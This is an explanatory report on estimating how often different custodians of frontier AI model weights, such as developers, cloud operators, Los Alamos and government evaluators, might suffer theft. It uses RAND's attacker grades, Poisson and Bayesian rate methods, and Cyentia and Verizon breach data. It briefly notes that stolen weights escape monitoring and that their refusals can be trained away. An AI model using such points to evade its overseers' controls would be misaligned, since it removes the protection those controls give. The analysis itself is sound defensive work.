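# Comparing breach rates across institutions that might hold frontier AI model weights

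## What model weights are and who might hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A developer sets up a network with a very large number of these values, feeds it text and other data, and adjusts the values until the network predicts the data well. The final values are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models are those that match or beat the most capable models of their day. The weights of such a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but they can be copied like any other file.

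A custodian is an institution that holds a copy of an asset and is responsible for protecting it. AI companies are the obvious custodians of weights. Cloud providers, government agencies, outside testers and large customers might hold them too, and at least one government laboratory almost certainly does. Arguments about who should hold weights, including the proposal that a single government project should build the most advanced AI, usually assume that one kind of institution protects secrets better than another. Breach rates offer a way to check this assumption. A breach rate is the number of times custodians of one kind have lost a valuable digital asset, divided by the time they spent holding it. Nobody can yet calculate breach rates directly for weights, because the public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading company's private weights by an outside attacker. The evidence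 has to come from institutions that have long held comparable assets, such as weapons designs, source code and cryptographic keys.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on the subject. It focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the know-how. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of the network, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent for about 750 words. These estimates are for 2023 models, and the exact figures matter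 less than the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using one.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A company can cancel and replace a stolen password, but a developer that withdraws a model from its own service can't stop the stolen copy from working. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND's notes refer to a language model from Meta that appeared online in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

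The thief also gets the model without most of its safeguards. Customers normally use a private model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the company's servers and returns an answer while the weights stay on those servers. The company can log, filter and limit that traffic, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's machines. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but anyone who holds the weights can remove much of that behaviour with a modest amount of extra training. RAND called abuse of a model without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights.

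The size of frontier weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) would take about four and a half hours to copy out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days if the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabit per second. RAND's higher security levels include limits of this kind, but the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about them. Some regarded them as an incredibly useful tool, and others as both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

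Size also separates weights from an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from RAND, covers the techniques behind the models, which are found in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A developer can isolate weights on a few guarded servers but cannot isolate the techniques this way. Access to the weights can, however, reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

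### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

How well a custodian protects something depends on who is trying to take it. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the team, time and money behind a single operation. The figures for each grade are rough upper limits, so a grade also includes less capable operations.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
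|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
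| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups, standard operations | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

OC3 groups criminal gangs with insiders, meaning employees or contractors who use their authorised access to take or leak an asset, on the grounds that robust defence against either costs about the same. The grade is awkward because the defensive measures overlap only in part. An institution that vets its staff strictly but updates its software slowly could do well against insiders and badly against gangs, and a single grade would hide the difference.

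RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that can probably stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. SL3 calls for weights kept centrally on dedicated devices, software interfaces that make copying hard, a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of defence. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US intelligence, and eight independent layers. RAND words its claim for SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" attackers of the matching grade, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attackers of its grade.

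In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being, and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The main difficulty is protecting the copies in daily use, because a model that answers customers over the internet cannot sit on an isolated network. RAND suggested a device for AI modelled on the hardware security module, which uses a secret key internally and never releases it. A 2026 proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, offers a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

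These levels are based on the judgement of 32 interviewed experts, supplemented by documents, and are not breach rates. The experts disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's scores for the feasibility of each method of attack also describe a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of a breach rises with repeated attempts. For illustration, if an operation of a given grade had a 2 percent chance of success, thirty independent attempts would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98³⁰). RAND believes the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that figure covers all their targets together. We therefore cannot infer a custodian's record of losses from its security level alone.

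### Who holds weights now

Custody matters only for weights that a developer keeps private, because once a company publishes its weights, as some do, there is no point in guarding any particular copy. For private models, RAND listed five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access through an API, and on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. An AI company could in principle keep the first four on its own premises.

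AI companies hold weights because they make them. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes weights as sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to scale this back. This practice would not meet RAND's SL2, under which weights are stored only on servers. Several of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens, but others found this unnecessary or unworkable.

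It is less clear whether cloud and data-centre operators should count as holders of model weights. A model's weights must be in the memory of the machines that run it, so a developer that rents machines places its weights in someone else's building. Whether the operator could read them depends on encryption, who has the keys and contract terms that outsiders mostly cannot see. One technical remedy is confidential computing, which protects data even while the processor works on it, so that the machine's administrators cannot simply read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. Until a developer shows that such a barrier is in place, it seems prudent to count the cloud operator as a custodian, because it controls physical access, the hardware and the staff who service it.

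One concrete case involves a government laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced a deal with the US national laboratories, which Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) covered the same day. In OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company committed to working with Microsoft to put o1, or another of its "o-series" reasoning models, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reported on 28 August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier in the year and was now running OpenAI's models on its own processors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified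 the model as o3.

A model can run on a machine's processors only if its weights are loaded there, and a system on a classified network would not call OpenAI's public servers. The weights of o3, or some protected form of them, must therefore have been on laboratory hardware. This is a strong inference from how the system works, but it does not show who controlled the decryption keys, if there were any, or whether laboratory staff could have copied the file.

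The newer US arrangement for testing models before release rests on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The word "weights" does not appear in the order, and "access" could mean anything from an account on the developer's servers to a full copy of the weights.

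The framework might settle the matter, but the White House has kept it private. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, people briefed on the document described models stored in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could reach them and detailed logs of who did. "Stored" suggests a copy in government hands, but it would also fit a locked-down environment run by the developer. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, sources still listed who has access to the models and who reviews them among the unanswered questions, and said companies were working largely from memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on 13 October. On the public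 evidence, the order neither requires anyone to hand over weights nor prevents a developer from doing so.

A similar ambiguity surrounds outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities. In the United States, the main official evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their unreleased models. Here too, the reported term is "access", which need not mean holding the weights. Most testing consists of sending a model questions and tasks and studying its responses, which an API allows, and an evaluator who needs to examine the model's internals can do so on the developer's machines. RAND similarly said that most users don't need free read access to the full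 weights. An evaluator might still hold a copy, for instance to test on a classified network, but evaluation doesn't inherently require it.

Customers that run a model on their own premises hold a copy of its weights. Los Alamos is one such customer, as well as a government laboratory. No public register lists the others. A bank or defence contractor that runs a private model in its own data centre would belong in the same group. In these cases the developer depends on a security team it neither hires nor manages.

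These arrangements mostly add custodians. When o3 went to Los Alamos, OpenAI kept its own copy, so a thief needed to succeed in only one of the two places. RAND notes that a single extra, less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. It also lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Individual breaches therefore don't show whether companies or governments are better custodians. A fair comparison would require knowing how many institutions of each kind held assets comparable to model weights, how long they held them, which attackers they faced, and how many lost them.

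## Defining the event and computing a rate

To compute a breach rate, an analyst first has to decide which events count as a loss, which institutions to compare and how to measure the time at risk. These choices can change the result tenfold or more, so a breach rate means little unless its author states them.

### What counts as a loss

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly survey of security failures by the US telecommunications company Verizon, defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data has definitely reached an unauthorised party. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding is usually an incident but not a breach, because no data leaves. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the cyber risk research firm Cyentia Institute, defines incidents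 in much the same way. Neither definition singles out asset theft, in which the thief takes the custodian's most valuable asset itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip designer's most valuable asset is one set of design files. In ten years it has 40 incidents, including ransomware infections, website outages and lost laptops. Six of them are breaches, in which data reaches an outsider, mostly customer records and staff email. In one of those six, the thief takes the design files. The company's annual rate is 4 if the analyst counts all incidents, 0.6 if they count only breaches, and 0.1 if they count only thefts of the design files.

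No fixed ratio converts one of these rates into another. A second designer with 10 incidents and one theft over the same decade would look four times safer by incidents but no safer by thefts. The ratio depends on what else the institution does. A bank with millions of online customers has many incidents unrelated to its most valuable secrets, while a laboratory on an isolated network has few such incidents.

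Asset theft also needs a rule for borderline cases, such as when a thief takes a third of the files, an encrypted copy without the key, or an outdated version. For model weights, a workable rule is to count the theft if the thief can run the model with what they took. Analysts should choose the rule before reading the cases, because it is easy to be lenient with an institution they trust.

### Choosing the comparison group

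An analyst who estimates an AI developer's breach rate from other institutions' rates can find institutions that share the developer's sector, kind of asset or attackers, but rarely all three.

Sector groups are the easiest to find, since breach databases sort victims by industry. But an industry code groups a company guarding one extremely valuable file with thousands that hold only customer records. Sectors also face different attackers. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 21 percent of breaches in education to espionage, against 3 percent in finance. In 2024 data that Cyentia Institute obtained from the threat-tracking service Feedly, none of the three groups behind the most attacks on finance was among the top three for the public sector.

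Institutions that hold similar assets, such as secret source code or weapons designs, are a closer comparison. There are fewer of them, though, and some of the best-documented thefts happened decades ago, when spies had to carry out paper. Their assets also differ from model weights in ways that affect theft, such as size. A cryptographic key would fit in a text message, while frontier weights run to terabytes.

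Grouping by attacker means collecting the institutions that leading state hacking groups (OC4 and OC5 in RAND's grading) have targeted. This matches the threat best, but outsiders usually learn who attacked an institution only after the attack succeeds and an investigator traces it. The list leaves out institutions that quietly fought off the same groups, so the calculated breach rate is too high.

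To estimate a breach rate for weights, it seems best to start with institutions that hold a similar asset, because the event of interest is theft of that asset. The analyst can then adjust for differences in attackers and use the sector figure as a rough check. If the three groups give rates that differ tenfold, the analyst should report the range.

### Counting custodian-years

A custodian-year is one custodian holding the asset for one year. A laboratory that receives the asset on 1 July has added half a custodian-year by the end of December. The total has to include every institution that held the asset, whether or not it had a breach.

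Suppose eight custodians held similar secrets, five for ten years, two for four years and one for two years, for a total of 60 custodian-years. If two of the eight suffered a theft, the rate is 2/60, or about 0.033 thefts per custodian-year. Counting only the two victims, each with ten years of exposure, would give 2/20, or 0.1, which is three times too high.

Custodians with no recorded incidents are hard to find because nobody reports on them. Cyentia Institute bases its published probabilities only on organisations already in its incident database, because nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide. It acknowledges that this leaves out "some extremely secure or lucky firms" and prefers the resulting higher estimate because it is more cautious. This is reasonable for a company planning its own defences, but it can distort a comparison between kinds of custodian, because the database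 may omit far more incident-free organisations of one kind than of another.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one custodian. Cyentia found an unusually high incident rate among holding companies, and suspects that its data attributes subsidiaries' incidents to them. An analyst who counts thefts by parent company must also count exposure by parent company. For weights, the sensible unit is the institution, not the copy. A model that its developer runs in 20 of its own data centres adds one custodian-year each year, while a model held by its developer and an outside laboratory adds two.

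### From a rate to a probability

The two basic formulas are:

rate = thefts ÷ custodian-years

chance of at least one theft in t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The second formula extends the previous section's reasoning about repeated attempts. If we divide a year into a very large number n of short intervals, each with a chance of theft of rate/n, the chance of no theft in any of them is (1 − rate/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rate) as n grows. Subtracting that limit from 1 gives the chance of at least one theft in the year. Statisticians call this kind of process a Poisson process.

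For the invented chip designer, the annual chance of at least one event is about 98 percent for incidents, 45 percent for breaches and 9.5 percent for theft of the design files. When the rate is low, the annual chance almost equals the rate. Over longer periods, the chance falls further below the rate multiplied by the number of years. A rate of 0.1 a year gives a 63 percent chance of at least one theft in ten years, not 100 percent.

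For weights, the right quantity is the probability of at least one theft, because the first theft causes most of the damage. For ordinary incidents, the number of incidents also matters. Cyentia Institute argues in *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025) that models allowing for several events a year are more realistic.

The Poisson formula holds only if thefts are independent and the rate is constant. Independence fails when one attack makes others more likely, for example because many institutions run the same flawed software. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) describes how earlier researchers modeling the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list of data breaches replaced the Poisson model with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. According to *A stochastic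 SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), other researchers have used epidemic models for the same purpose.

For the same average rate, clustering concentrates thefts in fewer years, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one theft. Clustering also makes a record without thefts weaker evidence that the rate is low. If five developers depend on one supplier and the same attack would succeed against all of them, watching them for three years provides closer to three years of evidence than to fifteen.

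A constant rate is also doubtful for weights, because their value to a thief rises as models improve and the means of attack are changing. Verizon's incident data ends in October 2025, and the company notes that AI-assisted research into software flaws has had a growing effect since then. If an analyst can estimate a separate rate for each year, the sum of those rates can replace rate × t in the formula. Illustrative rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 over three years add up to 0.17, which gives a chance of about 16 percent.

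Using an average rate for custodians whose rates differ causes a further error. Suppose half of a group has a rate of 0.2 thefts a year and the other half has a rate of zero. The average is 0.1, and the formula gives a 63 percent chance of theft over ten years for a custodian picked at random. The true figure is about 43 percent, because half the custodians have an 86 percent chance and the rest have no chance.

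### When the record shows no thefts

No outside theft of a leading company's private weights has been confirmed, so the first formula gives a rate of zero, which should not be taken as the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the same problem in medicine and other fields, with examples such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatal accident.

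When no thefts have been observed, the usual approach is to put an upper bound on the rate using the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no thefts in T custodian-years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

Suppose five developers each held valuable weights for three years without a theft. That is 15 custodian-years, so the bound is 3/15, or 0.2 thefts per custodian-year. The second formula converts this to an annual chance of theft of at most about 18 percent for each developer.

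The 18 percent figure is an upper bound on the annual chance, not an estimate of it. If the rate were higher than 0.2 a year, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Much lower rates fit the record better. At 0.05 a year the record would stay clean about 47 percent of the time, and at 0.01 about 86 percent. The bound mostly reflects how short the record is. Lowering it to 0.01 a year would take a clean record of 300 custodian-years, or 60 years for five developers. Even that calculation would assume that victims had detected and disclosed every theft, which they may not have.

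Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank custodians. Suppose three government laboratories each held weights for two years, also without a theft. Their bound is 3/6, or 0.5 per custodian-year, which is higher than the developers' 0.2 only because the laboratories have fewer custodian-years. Now suppose a third group had one theft in 15 custodian-years, an observed rate of about 0.067. An analyst who used the bound for the groups without thefts and the observed rate for this one would rank the only group that had a theft as the safest. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three for comparisons may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent conclusions.

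### Adding prior information

A Bayesian estimate avoids the mixing by treating every group the same way. The analyst states a belief about the rate, called the prior, before looking at the data, and then updates it. A gamma distribution with parameters c and d is a convenient prior for rates. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, explains that c is often interpreted as a number of events already seen, and d as the exposure in which they occurred. After y thefts in T custodian-years, the mean of the updated distribution is (c + y) ÷ (d + T).

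The table applies this to the five developers, with y = 0 and T = 15. Statisticians use the first three priors when they want to add as little information as possible. The last two are invented to represent an analyst who starts from a reassuring record elsewhere and one who starts from an alarming record.

| Prior | Thefts assumed (c) | Custodian-years assumed (d) | Average rate after the data | 95% upper limit |
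|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| Kerman's "neutral" prior | 1/3 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| Reassuring (invented) | 1 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Alarming (invented) | 2 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.19 |

For the same clean record, different priors give average rates that differ more than fivefold. Even the three priors meant to add little information give rates that differ threefold, and more clean years would not reduce that ratio. Kerman points out that with no observed events, the result relative to the exposure depends only on the information in the prior. The neutral prior normally makes the true rate about equally likely to lie above or below the observed one, but not when the observed rate is zero.

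Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst in this position should use real prior information and state it openly. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the risk. Starting from the old agent's record instead, they reach an average estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper limit of 0.11 percent. For weights, the equivalent prior information would be the theft record of similar assets, such as source code. That record is a much weaker guide, because weights resemble source code less closely than a new contrast agent resembles an old one, and because theft, unlike a drug reaction, is deliberate.

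They also show that a deliberately high estimate can mislead. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, while the average from a Bayesian estimate gave 5.3 percent. The high estimate of the false-alarm rate made the danger look smaller. Similarly, an upper bound on the developers' theft rate is cautious when a developer is deciding how much to spend on security. But the same bound favours moving the weights to a government laboratory, so it is not cautious in an argument for that move if the laboratory's own rate is unknown.

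### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to compare famous cases without a denominator. An author lists well-known thefts from government agencies and technology companies and concludes that the type of institution with the longer list is the worse custodian, without saying how many institutions of each type held something similar. Leaving out that number can reverse a ranking. Cyentia Institute found that small businesses accounted for the largest share of incidents, but that large corporations had far more incidents per firm.

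Percentages can also leave out institutions that had no breach. Verizon found ransomware in 48 percent of the breaches it studied, but in an appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this as a 48 percent chance of being hit. The figure is a share of the breaches that someone detected and reported. Any figure that begins "of all breaches" has the same limits.

Mixed event definitions are harder to spot because writers use "breach", "hack" and "attack" loosely. A comparison that takes its two figures from different sources may have this problem. Even within a single source, the result can depend on which event is counted. Verizon counted almost three times as many incidents in finance as in education, but nearly the same number of breaches in each. Comparing one sector's incidents with the other's breaches would be meaningless.

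A single campaign can also look like many separate failures. According to Verizon, in 2025 a criminal group used access tokens taken from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, to get into customer databases that Google, Zscaler, Cisco and other firms kept with the software company Salesforce. The group later broke into another supplier, Gainsight, and reached 285 more Salesforce systems. Analysts can identify such campaigns by looking for clusters of victims with the same dates and supplier. Every custodian that lost the asset still belongs in the numerator, but the analyst should calculate the uncertainty as if there had been one event. Otherwise one weak supplier can make a whole class of custodians appear to have a reliably high breach rate, even though the breaches might not recur once those custodians stop using that supplier.

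## What the large breach databases show by sector and size

Two large collections of records cover both companies and governments. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records from 2008 to 2024 to estimate how likely an organisation is to have an incident in a given year. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches from the twelve months to October 2025. Neither firm counts asset thefts separately, but their figures help answer the narrower questions of how much an institution's size and sector matter and whether governments in general lose data more often than companies do.

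### The annual chance of an incident

A Cyentia Institute study sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimates that a typical organisation's chance of having at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5 percent in 2008 to 9.3 percent by the end of the study period. The study uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents, which the data company Zywave compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia counted each organisation's incidents in overlapping twelve-month windows and fitted a statistical model to the counts.

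The sector figures are fairly close to that average. Manufacturing has the highest, at 11.2 percent, followed by the public sector at 10.9, healthcare at 9.1, information at 8.4 and finance at 6.8. An AI developer would probably fall under "information", the US statistical category that includes software publishers, telecoms firms and data hosts.

An incident in this study can be an intrusion, a ransomware infection, a defaced website, a stolen laptop or a system failure with no attacker. Cyentia sorts incidents by these types, not by what the attacker took. The 9.3 percent figure must therefore be well above the chance of a publicly known asset theft.

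The public record is also thinnest for the attackers who matter most for weight security. Reported incidents levelled off from about 2013, which Cyentia links to the rise of state hacking groups that stay hidden instead of taking data and leaving. Recent incidents are missing too, because reports arrive late. The database shows a drop at the end of 2024, but the threat-tracking service Feedly found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter, enough to eliminate the drop.

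### The effect of size

Cyentia Institute expresses the effect of size as a multiplier for each revenue band, relative to the median organisation. Multiplying each one by 9.3 percent gives a rough annual chance for that band, which Cyentia did not publish. The table compares these figures with estimates from the 2022 and 2020 editions of the study. The 2022 edition has two columns because Cyentia calculated its figures with two different denominators.

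| Annual revenue | Multiplier (2025) | Implied annual chance (2025) | 2022, only organisations with a recorded incident | 2022, all registered US firms | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 6% | not estimated | not estimated | 2% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6% | 11.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 2% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
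| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% | 21.9% | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% | 29.3% | 29.3% | just over 75% |

A frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would thus have about a 23 percent chance of a publicly recorded incident in a year. A developer that belongs to a company the size of Google or Microsoft would have about a 32 percent chance. Both estimates may be too low, because they are close to the 2022 figures in Cyentia Institute's table of chances by revenue. When Cyentia updated the table in June 2025, it reported that the chances had risen substantially since 2022.

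Multiplying again by sector would probably count part of the size effect twice, because sectors differ in how many large firms they contain. The 2025 study's appendix lists a multiplier of 1.55 for information firms, which would raise the 23 percent to 36. An analyst should use either the size multiplier or the sector multiplier, but not both, unless the data company can supply a figure for large information firms.

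The estimates for the largest firms are also unstable. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, reported the 75 percent figure from Cyentia's first edition, but two years later the estimate was 29 percent. Both editions measured incidents against counts of US firms, so a change of denominator can't explain the fall. Few companies have revenue above $100 billion, so a handful of frequent victims can change the average substantially.

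The 2020 figures also illustrate the risk of projecting an annual chance over many years. Cyentia estimated that one in four of the thousand largest US companies would have an incident in any given year. If each company had an independent 25 percent chance every year, about 94 percent would have had at least one incident in a decade (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The actual share was 60 percent. A gap like this is expected when rates differ between companies.

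How far the multiplier applies to weights depends on why size matters, which isn't obvious. Severski, a data scientist at Cyentia, told Claims Journal that a growing organisation attracts attackers because people think of it more often. Large firms also have more staff, computers and suppliers through which something can go wrong, and journalists and regulators watch them more closely. Of these factors, only attackers' attention has much effect on the risk that one closely guarded file is stolen.

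*Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reports a similar pattern in a different kind of data, scores for thousands of companies from the security ratings firm CyberCube. Exposure to attack rose with revenue in all eight sectors. Security scores were fairly high for very small firms, lowest for firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and highest for the largest. The paper's explanation is that attackers mostly ignore tiny firms and the largest firms can afford strong defences, while firms in between are worth attacking but can't pay for comparable protection. CyberCube's scores come from a model rather than counts of actual incidents, so they may partly reflect the modellers' expectations about size.

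Revenue is a particularly poor guide to an AI developer's breach risk. It is a proxy for how attractive a company is to attackers, and it works tolerably well for a retailer with customer records. But a young developer might earn little and still hold weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Its multiplier of 0.80 or less would make its risk look below average, even though it would have an asset as valuable as a very large company's and only a small company's security team. The same problem applies to outside evaluators, which may have very little revenue.

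### Who is missing from the denominator

Cyentia Institute calls an incident rate based only on organisations in its database an upper bound, because calculating it this way assumes that every organisation prone to incidents has already had one. In 2022 it also published a lower bound, based on all registered US firms, including many that hardly use computers or have no duty to disclose incidents. The 2025 edition of its report gives only the upper bound.

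In the table's 2022 columns, the chance for firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million is 11.5 percent on one denominator and 0.5 percent on the other, a 25-fold difference. For firms above $100 billion the two figures are nearly identical, presumably because almost every such company has had a recorded incident and is therefore in the database. The choice of denominator thus matters little for very large developers but greatly changes the estimates for small evaluators or start-ups.

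The denominator also affects how strong the size effect looks. In 2022, the largest firms were about 2.5 times as likely to have an incident as firms in the $10 million to $100 million band under the upper bound, and about 64 times as likely under the lower bound. The 2025 multipliers correspond to the upper bound, so they probably understate the gap between the largest firms and ordinary small firms.

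Calculating breach rates from only the organisations in the database can completely hide a difference between kinds of custodian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst follows 1,000 government laboratories and 1,000 companies for ten years. Every laboratory has one incident, but only 100 of the companies do. Dividing by the organisations in the database gives 1,000 incidents over 10,000 laboratory-years and 100 incidents over 1,000 company-years, or 0.1 incidents per organisation a year for both. Counting all the companies lowers their rate to 0.01, a tenth of the laboratories' rate. In practice nobody can say which sector this method makes look safer by comparison.

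### Two sector rankings in one study

An appendix to the 2025 study, which updates a chart from the 2022 edition, ranks sectors differently from the main chart. In it, Cyentia Institute compares each sector with the median. Education has the highest multiplier, at 1.60, followed by information at 1.55, professional services at 1.50 and finance at 1.44. Healthcare and the public sector share fifth place at 1.34. Manufacturing, which has the highest chance in the main chart, is near the median at 1.03.

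The study's main chart and its appendix rank government and companies in opposite orders. In the main chart, the public sector's chance of an incident is 1.3 times that of information firms and 1.6 times that of finance. In the appendix, it is about 0.86 times that of information firms and 0.93 times that of finance. People arguing for or against government custody could therefore both cite this study.

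The two charts probably differ because they cover different periods. The main chart tracks how each sector's chance has changed and ranks the sectors by the latest estimate. The appendix recreates a chart that summarised a whole decade in earlier editions. Manufacturing's chance rose from about 2 percent to 11 percent in fifteen years, so it would rank high on the latest estimate and near the middle on a long-run average. Cyentia doesn't explain the difference, so an analyst who needs one figure should say which chart it came from. The latest estimate seems better for decisions about the next few years, but late reports distort it most.

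Sector may not matter very much. In the 2022 edition, which also ranked information and finance slightly above the public sector, all the sectors lay between 0.77 and 1.17 times the public sector's chance. Cyentia Institute noted that organisations within an industry vary far more than industries do, and its published model supports this. Cyentia tried a plain Poisson model, among others, and settled on a version in which each organisation has its own rate. With the parameters it gives for the upper bound, the median organisation has about 0.10 incidents a year, and roughly two-thirds of organisations lie between 0.04 and 0.24. The top of that range is six times the bottom, while the highest sector's chance is only about one and a half times the lowest's. Knowing whether a custodian is a government agency or a software company is therefore much less useful for estimating its rate than knowing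 which agency or company it is.

### The mix of motives in Verizon's breaches

Verizon collects its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. It has no count of the organisations these contributors watched, so its figures show the mix of breaches in each sector but not the breach rate.

Verizon records attackers' motives, which Cyentia's sector figures leave out. Espionage is the relevant motive for weights, because developers and governments worry most about states that want a rival's model. The table covers four sectors, with the two columns on chances taken from Cyentia Institute and the rest from Verizon.

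| Sector | Latest annual chance of an incident | Multiplier in the appendix | Breaches recorded | Share with an espionage motive | Share involving insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 10.9% | 1.34 | 2,410 | 33% | 44% |
| Information | 8.4% | 1.55 | 1,099 | 16% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 11.2% | 1.03 | 2,713 | 15% | 5% |
| Finance | 6.8% | 1.44 | 1,300 | 3% | 12% |

The espionage shares don't show that spies break into government agencies twice as often as into information companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 agencies have 100 breaches, of which 33 are espionage, while 1,000 companies have 300 breaches, of which 48 are. The espionage share is 33 percent for the agencies and 16 percent for the companies, as in Verizon's data, but spies have breached more of the companies. A sector's espionage share falls when criminals attack it more often, even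 if spies attack it as often as before. Frequent criminal attacks are probably much of the reason that finance's share is 3 percent.

The motive percentages also cover fewer breaches than they seem to. Verizon leaves out breaches with an unknown motive, so the 33 percent espionage share for public administration applies to only 1,201 of the sector's 2,410 breaches. That is roughly 400 espionage breaches, or 16 percent of the sector's total. In all other sectors combined, Verizon knows the motive in about 84 percent of cases. If that rate holds for information companies, espionage accounts for about 13 percent of all their breaches rather than 16 percent. The gap between government and information companies would then shrink from 17 percentage points to about 3.

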